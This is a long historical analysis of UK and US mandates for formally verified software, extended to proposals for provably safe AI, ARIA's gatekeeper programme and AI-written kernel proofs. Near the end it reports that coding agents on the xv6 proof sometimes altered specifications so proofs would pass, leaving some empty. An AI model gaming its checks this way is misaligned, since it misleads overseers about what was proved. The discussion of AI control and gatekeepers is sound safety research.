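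However, no one showed that the software was faulty. The Dutch were flying with related avionics, and the British helicopters may have been safe. Keeping them in storage was also dangerous. The committee found that troops in Afghanistan had to make more journeys by road, and that special operations relied on older Chinooks whose added night equipment made them harder to fly. Strict rules about evidence can reduce the risk from software but increase other risks, and the ministry's software standards included no method for taking those into account.

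The ministry also solved the problem without answering the question about the software. Reversion removed the unusual cockpit, so the ministry no longer needed a safety case for it. This may often be the cheapest option for a buyer with an imported product and no evidence that it is safe.

The case mainly shows how the mandate could fail to bind a supplier. A defence standard applied only if a contract invoked it, but the people who cleared aircraft to fly expected evidence that met British standards whatever the contract said. Boeing had met its contract, so the ministry had to pay for the difference. The failed plan was also an early example of the goal-based approach, since the ministry had accepted an argument from similarity in place of a specified analysis. Nobody properly tested that argument's main premise until the helicopters had arrived.

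### Why the ministry brought 00-55 back

After 2005, people expected 00-56 to provide guidance on developing and buying safety-related software. Jolliffe reports that this guidance "proved elusive", despite several attempts to write material that would help the ministry's suppliers. The obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The ministry wanted clarity and consistency in its software purchases, so it decided to reissue 00-55.

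The downloads are weak evidence that anyone preferred the old rules, since engineers maintaining older equipment would have needed a copy anyway. The failed attempts at guidance matter more. The critics of goal-based standards seem to have been right on this point, because such a standard depends on a shared understanding of what good evidence looks like, and after nearly ten years the ministry had not managed to write one down.

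But the ministry did not restore the old requirement. The version of 12 December 2014 has the familiar number and a different approach. It applies to "programmable elements", which include programmable electronic hardware as well as software. DE&S's *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from the ministry's procurement organisation, lists five objectives. In plainer words, they are:

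1. Define safety requirements that deal with the element's contribution to hazards.
2. Preserve those requirements as designers break them down into more detailed ones.
3. Demonstrate that the element satisfies them.
4. Identify and reduce the effects of failures caused by unintended behaviour that emerges in the element.
5. Have as much confidence in all of this as the element's contribution to risk calls for.

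A supplier could meet the third objective with a proof, or perhaps with a set of tests. Like the integrity levels of 1997, the fifth objective requires stronger evidence where a failure would be more dangerous.

To meet the objectives, the supplier normally follows an open standard from outside the ministry. DE&S cites DO-178 for aircraft software, DO-254 for aircraft electronics, and 61508, the general standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission eventually produced. In 1989 the ministry had justified 00-55 by the lack of an adequate international standard. By 2014 it considered several adequate, and 00-55 had become largely a guide to choosing one and adding whatever military use required.

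This approach restored some of the clarity buyers had lost. Contracts could name a published standard that suppliers already knew how to price, and suppliers could reuse much of the evidence for civilian customers. Companies could also no longer object that they had to do special formal work for the ministry alone.

### What the current text requires

The 2014 version was interim and open for comment until December 2015. The Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2016) replaced it and included an annex on how to adopt an open standard. The next revision has the same title and is dated 28 July 2021.

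The scope of the 2021 issue states that the ministry uses civil standards where possible and military ones only when necessary. The preferred route is recognised good practice under an open standard with a proven record. A contractor who wants to use other practices must propose and justify them. Neither this scope nor the five objectives of 2014 mention formal methods.

Suppliers can still use formal methods if the civil standard they choose provides for them. The MAA's 2015 proposal, for example, accepted the aviation standard DO-178C with its supplements, alongside a safety case. DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, explains how a developer can use proof to meet some of the standard's objectives, but a supplier can also follow DO-178C without proving anything. In 1997, a supplier working at the top level had to justify leaving out formal work. Now it needs no special reason to leave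 it out, and must justify using proof if its chosen standard makes no provision for it.

Parts of the 2021 text address the kind of problem the Chinook had. The standard applies to off-the-shelf and open-source products as well as new ones, and its scope section warns that separately developed elements may be incompatible with the rest of a system. Contractors must document any assumptions they make about that system and, where possible, validate them. An assumption that the cockpit is similar to the Dutch one would count. But the standard still applies only as far as the contract provides, so the same problem could recur under a contract that left it out.

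The ministry also wanted the standard to cover any current or future technology, but conceded in the scope that this can probably never be fully achieved. If the standard does not cover a technology, the contractor has to propose a way of making up the shortfall, based on a "sensible application" of the assurance requirements, and a safety committee has to agree. The two sides therefore again have to negotiate what evidence is required for new kinds of system.

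Issue 5 of 00-55, which the Ministry of Defence published in July 2021, appears to be the latest edition, and a standards catalogue still listed it as current in April 2026. In October 2023 the Ministry published Issue 8 of the companion standard, 00-56, replacing "should" with "shall" in every requirement to avoid commercial ambiguity. Suppliers now have less room to dispute whether a safety requirement binds them, though they can still choose how to meet it.

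## Why neither mandate made verification common

Britain and the United States both stopped asking for proof, although Britain had asked through contracts and the United States through product ratings. This difference helps test the usual explanations, because an obstacle found in only one country can't explain both outcomes. The test is rough because there are few cases and they differ in many other ways.

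| Explanation | A case that supports it | A case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof cost too much | Honeywell expected at most 5 percent more sales from A1 | SHOLIS: Z proofs found more faults for the effort than any testing did |
| Skilled people and usable tools were scarce | LOCK could not hire enough mathematicians | SHOLIS: one company had the people and tools to finish |
| Government was too small a market | Digital cancelled its VAX kernel | British suppliers had a contract before the proving started |
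| Buyers waived the rule | The Chinook contract left out analysis of the code | The ministry enforced 00-55 on SHOLIS and still softened it |
| Evaluation was slow and unpredictable | Secure Computing avoided an A1 evaluation | 00-55 relied on each project's own auditor |
| Products were out of date on approval | The Center rated releases that vendors had already replaced | Ships and aircraft keep their equipment for decades |
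| The property proved was the wrong one | The Standard Mail Guard existed to bypass multilevel security | SHOLIS: the proofs covered the warnings the crew relied on |
| Function and assurance came bundled | KVM would have received a D | 00-55 had no bundled classes |

### Cost

In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency estimated that a properly designed monitor, as people then called an operating system, would probably cost at most 10 percent more than a minimally acceptable one. MacKenzie and Pottinger call this estimate optimistic, and it did not include any proof. Formal work alone later added about 22 percent to the software labour on LOCK and 21 percent to the comparable labour on SHOLIS. That is a large increase for a vendor who can't raise the price, but it looks modest beside the eight Chinooks, which cost 63 percent more than planned, partly because the ministry had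 too little evidence about their software.

The Tokeneer project is evidence against cost being the main obstacle. The National Security Agency asked Praxis to show that formal methods were practical by building an experimental system to control a secure enclave. According to Jones and Thomas, the agency found no faults in the software and said the team was the most productive it had ever seen. Praxis also trained two of the agency's interns to extend the system. Yet Praxis got no further work from the agency and sold no SPARK tools as a result. Thomas co-founded Praxis, so this is the seller's account, and an experimental system is easier to build than a product with demanding customers. Even so, if price had been the only objection, the project should have led to some orders.

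The cost was harder to accept because it came before the savings, which appear in testing and maintenance. Jones and Thomas explain that a formal project needs considerable work before anyone sees a benefit, which worries managers who judge progress by the amount of code. If one company builds a system and another organisation maintains it, the builder has little reason to do the formal work unless the contract pays for it.

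### People and tools

When the two governments wrote their rules, even specialists had poor tools. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) describes a Praxis project that began in 1987 and produced a 350-page specification in Z. The only type checker readily available was a research prototype that sometimes gave wrong answers. A type checker catches basic slips, such as adding a number to a list, which is much easier than checking a proof. Praxis delivered the software in June 1989, a month after the Ministry of Defence circulated a draft that would require an entire industry to verify code.

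Companies could train some of the people they needed fairly quickly. In the early 1980s, the British telecommunications company STC taught more than 200 engineers discrete mathematics and a specification method called VDM over two or three years. Praxis found that computer science graduates could start reading formal specifications after five days of classes, although Jones and Thomas add that writing good ones took longer and required experienced colleagues. Neither company's courses would have taught a beginner to complete difficult proofs. Companies could probably have found enough staff within a few years to meet a rule that required only formal specification, but not one that required code proof.

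Organisations also had to keep the people they trained. IBM's laboratory at Hursley worked with Oxford University until 1993 on using Z for CICS, a transaction-processing system for banks and retailers. The developers found more problems early and fewer overall, and the two organisations won a Queen's Award in 1992. When several of the Oxford participants met again in 2011, they found little trace of Z at Hursley. Jones and Thomas report that Z had probably had too few supporters inside IBM, that some had moved to other jobs, and that less sympathetic managers had taken over the choice of methods. No government had required IBM to use Z, so a badly designed mandate can't have caused Z's decline there.

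If weak tools had been the main obstacle, better ones should have revived government demand. In 2009 a team in Australia published a proof that the code of seL4, a very small operating-system kernel, matched its specification. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C, roughly the length of SCOMP's kernel. The team later extended the proof to the compiled program for one type of processor. This work achieved most of what the Orange Book proposed for class A2 and considered well beyond the state of the art.

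*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, describes how Boeing used the kernel in an unmanned helicopter. In 2013, professional attackers working for the US defence research agency gained so much control over the original version that they could have crashed it. Boeing's engineers, who were not verification specialists, then did most of the work of dividing the mission computer's software into parts that seL4 kept separate. During a flight in February 2017, malicious camera software attacked the mission computer but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation.

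The developers, who are assessing their own work, claim that engineers can now build such systems for less than traditional testing would cost. They concede that full verification still took too much effort for widespread use. The helicopter needed a proof only for the kernel and some of the code that connected the parts, and much of the other software remained unverified.

In 2014, five years after the seL4 proof, the American scheme gave up on broad evaluations of operating systems, and the British ministry reissued 00-55 without its old requirement for formal methods. Scarce expertise and poor tools are therefore a good explanation for the resistance in 1983 and 1991, but a much weaker one for why neither government asked for formal verification again once the technology had improved.

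### Customers

The American plan depended on vendors expecting enough sales. Lipner points out that the Anderson panel of 1972 hardly considered this. Its members assumed that the government would finish the research and ask for secure systems, and that capable suppliers would then offer them. But computer companies planned their products for a broad market in which the government was one of many customers.

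In the mid-1980s IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a kind of Unix, for its personal computer, but then gave it to a security consulting company instead of continuing to sell it. Demand was therefore weak even at B2, which required far less formal work than A1.

Schaefer explains why customers who wanted security might still not pay for it. The System Development Corporation used to break into its clients' computers, hoping to persuade them to fund proper repairs. But correcting the vendors' mistakes would have cost more than any one client could afford, and no client wanted to pay for repairs that would benefit every other customer with the same system. The clients also ordered the company not to reveal the flaws, and vendors faced no great pressure to fix them.

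A government rating scheme could in principle have solved this problem by combining the demand of many agencies. But that would have worked only if the agencies bought the rated products, and some didn't see the need. Schaefer recalls that when the Center was trying to make the Orange Book a department standard, more than one agency wanted it to be optional because there was "no validated computer security threat".

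Market size explains less about why verification stayed uncommon in Britain, but it gave suppliers with civilian or foreign customers a reason to resist the mandate. Jones and Thomas write that several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw the 1989 draft.

Firm enforcement changed what suppliers produced. Praxis wrote its proofs for a project on which the ministry had made 00-55 mandatory, and American vendors sought C2 ratings once agencies had to buy C2 products. The same approach might not have worked for A1. Vendors could often reach C2 by adding features to systems they already sold, but they usually had to build a new system to reach A1. An agency that insisted on A1 might have had no suitable product to buy for years.

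### Delay

Slow evaluation made a doubtful investment riskier, but it doesn't seem to have been decisive. Honeywell had already been through one A1 evaluation when it chose B3 for the next version of SCOMP, based on expected sales. The Common Criteria laboratories later worked faster than the Center had, but verified operating systems remained rare.

In 1991 the National Research Council suggested a quicker evaluation procedure for ordinary commercial products. Independent reviewers would examine the design, the vendor would release the product, and experience in the field would show how well the vendor had implemented the design. Repairs would become part of the evaluation instead of making it out of date. Early customers, however, would depend on mechanisms that nobody had fully checked. That may be acceptable for office computers, but it is much less so for military secrets, because a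 spy who finds a flaw will not report it.

Obsolescence was also mainly a problem for computer vendors. If anything, the long life of military equipment should have made proof more attractive to the Ministry of Defence, which could spread the cost over decades.

### The wrong property and the wrong package

The Bell–LaPadula rules suited some users. The Air Force Data Service Center in the Pentagon wanted programmers with only Secret clearances to develop models that analysts could apply to Top Secret data. The rules allowed the programmers' work to move up to the analysts while preventing the analysts' data from moving down. Lipner cites informal reports that the controls were useful there. The controls suited email badly, and networks made uses like email more common just as the first rated products were appearing.

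The SHOLIS proofs were much closer to what users needed, but they were harder to reuse. One model of secrecy could in principle serve every time-sharing computer, whereas a proof about helicopter landing limits is of little use for a missile range. Each British supplier therefore had to work out its own safety properties and prove them from scratch.

Bundling function with assurance kept formal proof out of some of the products that suited it best. After Europe separated the two, formal methods found a small but steady market in smart cards and data diodes. But the change did not bring them to general-purpose operating systems, so bundling at most partly explains why verification stayed rare.

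In the United States, the biggest problem was probably that customers would not pay enough for assurance. An awkward security model and slow evaluations made the products even less attractive. The British ministry could pay, but it asked for code proof before most suppliers had the skills or tools. Both governments stopped insisting on proof once they had learned how much work it involved, and the British ministry came to prefer letting suppliers choose their evidence.

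### The participants' verdicts

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book appears to have done more harm than good. In his view, it sent researchers, and to some extent vendors, down "blind alleys" that included mandatory security and its formal models, excessive documentation, and access controls that customers never used. The government was too small a market to change how vendors built products, and neither commercial nor government customers valued the specific changes it asked for.

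Schaefer defends the classes and blames the way the Center wrote and applied the rules. The drafters treated the glossary as an afterthought and did not ask experienced procurement officers to review the text. They also did not say that some requirements mattered more than others. If they had, he believes, evaluators and vendors could have avoided many bitter disputes and might have produced more A1 systems. A generation later, he could find essentially no commercial system in use with protection equal to that of the B2 version of Multics or the A1 GEMSOS.

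Roger Schell was harsher about the people who buy and build systems. In the abstract of a later conference paper, he wrote that the science of computer security was strong but suffered "unconscionable neglect". He argued that the community knew how to build systems with verifiable protection but lacked the "discipline, tenacity and will" to deploy them.

These verdicts partly reflect different ideas of success. Lipner judges the programme mainly by what customers bought and used. Schaefer and Schell care more about whether systems can resist a serious attack, so by their standard a product that few customers bought can still be a success.

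Lipner's case is stronger on features than on assurance. The Orange Book combined the two, so poor sales of systems with classification labels don't show what customers would have paid for better evidence about a system without labels. However, Honeywell's rough estimate of 5 percent is almost entirely about assurance, and it supports him.

If evaluation had been the main problem, as Schaefer argues, faster evaluations should have brought vendors back, and they did not. He could reasonably reply that by then the vendors had broken up their teams and customers had become used to ordinary products. Schell's explanation, a lack of will, is harder to test, and it doesn't fit well with Lipner's decision to cancel the VAX kernel after he had worked on the problem for nearly two decades. A lack of will among customers is more plausible, but that is close to saying demand was weak.

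European governments objected to the Orange Book's fixed combinations of security functions and assurance. According to the National Research Council, the British criteria originally had no fixed combinations. They gave vendors a language for claiming which controls a product used and which security objectives those controls met. West Germany kept a limited set of classes but graded function and assurance separately. The risk was that a vendor might choose a senseless combination, such as elaborate access controls with no log of who used them. The later certificates for data diodes are nonetheless evidence for the European approach.

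### What the mandates achieved

Even Lipner has no doubt that the Orange Book made vendors more aware of security. The programme also helped to form a profession. Most participating vendors employed one or more people to work on product security and evaluation, and a series of government conferences from 1979 to 2000 brought them together with researchers and evaluators. Lipner went on to create the Security Development Lifecycle, Microsoft's process for building more secure software, though he was already working on military computer security by the early 1970s, before the Orange Book was published.

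The Orange Book's C2 class may not deserve credit for basic security features such as access controls and audit logs, since vendors might have added them anyway. But the Orange Book did set the precedent for governments to evaluate commercial products. By the time Lipner wrote his history, 17 countries carried out evaluations under the Common Criteria and nine more accepted the results.

Schaefer credits the Orange Book with encouraging research, because vendors would have resisted building trusted systems without a published standard to build to. He also thinks many of the Center's guides, known as the Rainbow Series for their coloured covers, are still valuable. The main verification tools are harder to credit to the mandate, because developers had started work on them in the 1970s and early 1980s, often with money from agencies interested in computer security. The Center's later endorsement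 may have held the tools back.

In Britain, too, tool development began before the mandate. SPARK grew out of research at the ministry's establishment in Malvern, and its designers defined the first version in 1987, two years before the draft of 00-55. The Alvey Programme, which spent £350 million on information technology research from 1983, also supported formal methods. The mandate provided a demanding project, SHOLIS, on which to use SPARK's proof tools. According to Jones and Thomas, the ministry included several examples from SHOLIS in the 1997 standard, so later suppliers could see what acceptable formal work looked like.

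### Railways and cloud services

Formal methods lasted in railway signalling without being compulsory. EN 50128, a European standard for railway software first issued in 2001, recommended but did not require them at its higher integrity levels. The general standard IEC 61508 takes the same approach for its most critical functions. If such a function operates continuously, it may fail dangerously no more than about once in 100 million hours, or 11,000 years, which is very hard to demonstrate by testing. Jones and Thomas report that major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods mandatory at this level. Yet French railways were using formal methods before either standard existed. Craigen and colleagues included SACEM, a signalling system, among their 12 industrial cases in 1993. Developers then used the B-method, which links a specification to code through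 a series of proved steps, for software on line 14 of the Paris Metro. Two French companies, ClearSy and Systerel, later supported the method's main tool. The recommendation can't have started this work, but it probably made it easier to continue, because suppliers who could already produce proofs could use them to satisfy the standard.

Large internet companies took up formal methods without a comparable mandate. In 2013 Facebook bought Monoidics, which Peter O'Hearn had co-founded, and its engineers now use the group's analysis tools in their normal work. These tools search finished code for particular kinds of error, so they provide much less than the code proof that 00-55 demanded, but developers can use them without understanding the underlying mathematics. O'Hearn told Jones that engineers accepted the tools because they suited their work and because basic computer science had become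 much more widely known. At Amazon Web Services, Byron Cook led work on formal reasoning about the security of the company's cloud, and Jones and Thomas were struck by senior managers' public support for it. Both companies run the software they check, so they benefit directly when the analysis prevents a failure. The operator of the Paris Metro was in a similar position, but Honeywell would have had to pay for a second A1 proof itself while most of the benefit went to its customers.

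## What the two mandates imply for requiring proof of AI safety

Some AI safety researchers want governments to require proof again, this time from AI developers. Their proposals go further than class A1 or Def Stan 00-55 did.

### The proposals

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only guaranteed way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, because even a vastly more intelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. A proof can be extremely hard to find, but checking it takes little computation. They mention a proof checker written in only 300 lines of Python.

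Tegmark and Omohundro's main tool is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro would build this check into hardware. The chips that run AI would not run any program without a valid proof, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would not act without one. People would still decide, with help from AI, what the specifications should require.

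They compare this with drug regulation, under which a company needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration before it sells a new medicine. But drug approval rests mainly on statistical evidence from trials, so the comparison supports a weaker rule than theirs. Tegmark suggested a looser version in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, in which AGI would be illegal without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds.

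Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the powerful systems people deploy will mostly not be neural networks, the programs behind today's AI, which learn from examples and are very hard to analyse. A neural network would discover how to do a task, and other AI tools would then turn its method into ordinary code that someone could verify. Tegmark's example in the talk is a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted a Python program from it, and the researchers proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and it is far simpler than a program that can hold a conversation.

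Part of their case rests on a theorem of Kurt Gödel. They infer from it that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a malicious AGI may find. The inference is valid for a formal description of a system, but the violation may exist only in the description. If the axioms for the water tank in the first section don't include a working sensor, nobody can prove that the tank never overflows, because a tank with a broken sensor also fits the axioms, though the real sensor may work. A missing proof can therefore mean that the system is unsafe or that the description omits a fact the proof needs.

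Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more general scheme with these components:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects
- a **verifier**, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right

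The guarantee can be a proof that something never happens or an upper limit on its probability. For an AI system that controls the water tank, the world model would include how much water the plant uses, and the specification would require the water level to be between 0 and 10.

### The dispute over world models

Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme based on these ideas, replied to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considers the critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds the most substantive. The main objection is that a proof about a description does not rule out harm in the world. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a DNA sequence harmless would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

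Ammann answers that a world model can be accurate without being exact. In the tank example, the original proof assumed that the plant uses exactly 1 unit between readings. If the model instead allows any amount from 0 to 2, a refill still brings the level to 9 or 10, and a tank that isn't refilled holds at least 2 units, so the level stays between 0 and 10. The proof now holds even if nobody can predict the plant's consumption within that range. Loosening the model makes it more likely to be true, but it also reduces what the model can prove. If the model allows 3 units, a tank at 2 can run dry and the proof fails.

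Hatfield-Dodds replied under Ammann's post that it was "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind were feasible for the systems that matter. He complained that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when the question is feasibility, and general AI when the question is importance. Another commenter asked how anyone would build such a model of human psychology. This seems to me the hardest case for Ammann, because

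 the only model of a person that is certainly true is one in which the person may do anything, and nothing about safety follows from it. For pumps and power grids, which have known physical limits, Ammann has the better of the argument.

Omohundro gave a different answer on DNA in the same discussion. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would have to show only that the machine makes nothing else, which is far easier to prove. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and researchers who need a new one would have to wait for approval or ask for an exemption.

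Critics also object that the advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British programme, replied that the approach needs only a quantified limit on the risk. That is a fair reading of Dalrymple and colleagues, though Tegmark and Omohundro do write in terms of impossibility. A limit is only as reliable as the probabilities in the world model, which may rest partly on judgement, as the probabilities for the Hebrides missile range did.

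### ARIA changes course

The British programme is Safeguarded AI, which David Dalrymple launched and the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs with £59 million. According to the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers". A gatekeeper is a small, trusted program between an AI system and the world. The AI system proposes an action with a proof that the action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper blocks any action without a valid proof.

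ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. It had set aside £18 million to develop AI models for this kind of work, but ARIA (2025) explained in an interview that it now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon without its help. The money went to software tools for writing and checking proofs instead. ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, partly because, according to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Open availability is a problem for any mandate, because a government can require a company to put a gatekeeper around a model it hosts, but can't easily require the same of somebody running a downloaded copy.

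Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". The programme, which ends in late 2027, now concentrates on cybersecurity, where ARIA is giving eight projects £22 million to prove properties of production software and hardware. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), sets out eight-week cycles in which one team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the last week is for review. ARIA wants the attacks because a specification may leave out real routes of attack. The Orange Book also combined proof with attack teams.

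### The legal position

Tegmark suggested a new law, but the best-known AI laws, as adopted, do not make a mathematical proof a condition of deployment. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and to test and document their systems, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

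That doesn't rule out a narrower requirement in a technical standard or procurement contract. A contract for an AI system could contain an equivalent of 00-55 today without attracting much notice. The top levels of the Common Criteria do require formal methods, but only from vendors who want certification at those levels. A certificate for a chip or an operating system would cover that product's security functions, not the behaviour of an AI model running on it.

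### What proof costs now

The cost of proving things about ordinary software has fallen sharply. The clearest evidence is the verification of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe verifying its kernel with AI agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code, in 102 days, including the time spent building the mathematical framework. They spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus the cost of cloud computers.

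The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and its proof has about 1.6 million. The proof checker Rocq checks every step, so nobody has to read the proof. At the rates of the 1980s, one specialist would have needed four to 13 years to verify a kernel of that size.

The proof also goes deeper than the Orange Book's abandoned class A2 required. It concerns the 8,725 machine instructions that the compiler produces, so a compiler bug could not invalidate it, and it uses a detailed model of the processor. It covers power failures at any moment and several processors running at once, which the 1989 draft of 00-55 banned. One result is that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or an error message from a permitted list.

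seL4, the verified kernel from 2009, is a useful comparison:

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | About 9,300 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Lines of proof per line of code | About 22 | About 240 |
| Effort | About 27 person-years | 102 days |

The figures for seL4's code and proof are from *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), and the effort figure is from ARIA. If Kaashoek and Zeldovich were the only people working on xv6, and worked every day, they spent just over half a person-year. Per line of code, that is about one thirty-fifth of the effort for seL4. The comparison is rough because the two projects proved different things, and seL4's proofs include security properties that xv6's do not. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are also leading experts who planned the work in detail, and their instructions to the agents totalled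 about three times the length of their paper.

The methods changed quickly during 2026. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) used a theorem from seL4 to show why existing language models struggled with real proofs, and proposed a specially trained model with a separate program to repair its mistakes. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) described giving whole lemmas to a coding agent with no special training in proof. The xv6 paper followed in September.

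Success rates on standard tests depend heavily on the language. Dafny proves many steps automatically once the programmer supplies hints, whereas Lean usually needs a much more explicit proof. These are results for models available by 2025, so current models would probably do better:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Supply missing hints for Dafny programs, original study | About 68% |
| The same task, best single model in 2025 | 89% |
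| Write a verified program from a specification, Dafny | 82% |
| Write a verified program from a specification, Rust with the Verus tool | 44% |
| Write a verified program from a specification, Lean | 27% |

The 68 percent figure comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that traces the progress on Dafny. The 89 percent figure comes from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which covered 12,504 specifications. ARIA quotes the last three figures from the same study.

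In all these tests, somebody else had written the specification. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the AI has to write it. The researchers built formal specifications for 500 real problems from open-source software, all with known fixes. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85 percent of the problems without a specification, judging by the usual tests, and 95 percent with a correct one. Some of that gain came from learning which parts of the program to change, which alone raised the rate to 88 percent.

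The model did no better with specifications it wrote itself than with none. Only 56 percent of them passed an audit. Most of those that failed were correct about the functions they described but left out others that the fix depended on. The auditors were AI models, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the result fits the rest of the evidence that writing a program to meet a given specification has become much easier than writing the right specification.

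### Proofs about code and proofs about a network

All of these results concern ordinary programs. An AI product contains a lot of ordinary code, including the operating system, the software that lets a model use tools, and the checks on what the model may do. AI-written proofs can already help with such code. Proving something about the behaviour of the model itself is a different problem, because the model is a neural network.

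Researchers can sometimes calculate limits on the output of a small network. Suppose the input x is between 0 and 1, and two parts of the network each copy x. If the network subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0. A simple method that tracks only the range of each part, 0 to 1, gives a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. That range is correct but much too wide, and across many layers the excess can grow until the limits are useless. Better methods track how the parts are related, but they need more computation.

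Omohundro accepts that this approach is unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and therefore relies on gatekeepers. Ammann likewise writes that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable. She hopes to use certificates instead, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, if a ball in a bowl loses energy whenever it moves, we can tell that it will never climb out without predicting its path. An AI system could search for a similar quantity that always falls as the grid returns to normal.

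ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work at Oxford on certifying AI agents and a completed or closed project on verifying neural networks. Even a perfect verification method would still need a property to prove. An engineer can write down the property that a grid's frequency stays within certain limits, but not the property that a model never helps anyone build a weapon, because whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows and intends.

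### Which of the old obstacles remain

The comparisons below are inferences from the historical record and a small number of recent projects.

**Labour and skills.** AI weakens this obstacle more than any other. Agents can now do most of the proving, although people still have to design the framework and the specifications. If formal work had added 2 percent to LOCK's software labour instead of 22 percent, even the 5 percent of extra sales that Honeywell expected from A1 would probably have covered the cost. But AI also makes ordinary programming cheaper, so proof may still be expensive relative to the code. Vendors care about the ratio of the two costs, which nobody seems to have measured for a commercial product.

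**Proving each new release** has also become much easier. Any change to xv6's source code altered the compiled program and broke proofs throughout the project, but an agent repaired them all within several hours. But a government evaluation that took years would still leave the certificate out of date, however quickly the vendor updated the proof.

Choosing which property to prove is still a problem, and it may get worse as proofs become easier, since a company can now produce an impressive proof of something unimportant. Agents working on xv6 sometimes changed a specification to make its proof easier, occasionally leaving it with no real content. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then kept the specifications in separate files that the agents were told not to change.

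The two researchers also nearly accepted an empty result. The theorem about recovering files after a crash assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk, so it established nothing about files that existed before the crash. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it and found out only when they asked whether all the work was complete. Rocq could not have detected the problem, because the proof was valid.

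The xv6 project also found an error in the official mathematical model of the processor. The model allowed one processor to restore memory access that another had just withdrawn. Specialists had written the model for this purpose, and it described a digital device. A model of a city's power supply, or of the people who talk to a chatbot, would be much harder to get right.

A machine can check a proof in place of the Center's evaluators, which removes some of the delay and argument, but someone competent still has to judge whether the theorem is worth having and whether its assumptions hold. Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and part of ARIA's programme aims to help people audit them. After 2005 the Ministry of Defence failed to write guidance on what counts as good evidence, and AI-written proofs would not have supplied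 it.

**Waivers.** Cheaper proof reduces the temptation to waive a requirement, as American buyers did with A1, but does not remove it, because a deadline or an urgent need can matter more than the price. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that hardware enforce the requirement, so that an official could not ignore it. But someone would have to be able to change the hardware's rules, and would face the same pressure. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose formal rules for such changes, such as requiring a vote, which would make waivers more visible but would not prevent them.

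**Foreign products.** A government that buys an AI model from abroad may have no more access to its workings than the ministry had to the Chinook's avionics. As long as the government ran the surrounding system itself, it could build a verified gatekeeper around the model without the developer's help, which was not possible for software embedded in a cockpit. If it instead bought a complete service running on the developer's computers, it would depend on the developer for evidence that the proof matched the service. Ammann lists this as an open problem.

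### One rule worked through

Suppose a government let companies deploy an AI agent only if they had a proof that its software cannot take any action on an official list of banned actions. One banned action is paying money into an account that no authorised person has approved. A company wants to use an agent to pay its invoices.

The company puts a gatekeeper between the agent and the bank. Its specification is short:

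- If the account is on the approved list, send the payment.
- Otherwise, refuse and send nothing.

The property to prove is that every payment goes to an account on the approved list. Each request falls under one of the two cases, and neither can break the property, so it holds after any number of requests. A rule of this kind can be proved without proving anything about a neural network. The proof assumes nothing about the agent, which could be mistaken, hostile or under an attacker's control, so the company can replace the model with a new version without redoing the proof.

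The agent must also have no other route to the bank, which is the Anderson panel's requirement that a reference monitor be impossible to bypass. To prove this, the company needs a verified system underneath the gatekeeper. The xv6 proof provides a similar guarantee: a user can run an unverified program in a restricted mode, and the program cannot damage the kernel or change any files except through access it has been given. But xv6 is tiny compared with Linux, which has tens of millions of lines, so the company would probably have to run the agent on a small verified kernel or confine it to a separate machine.

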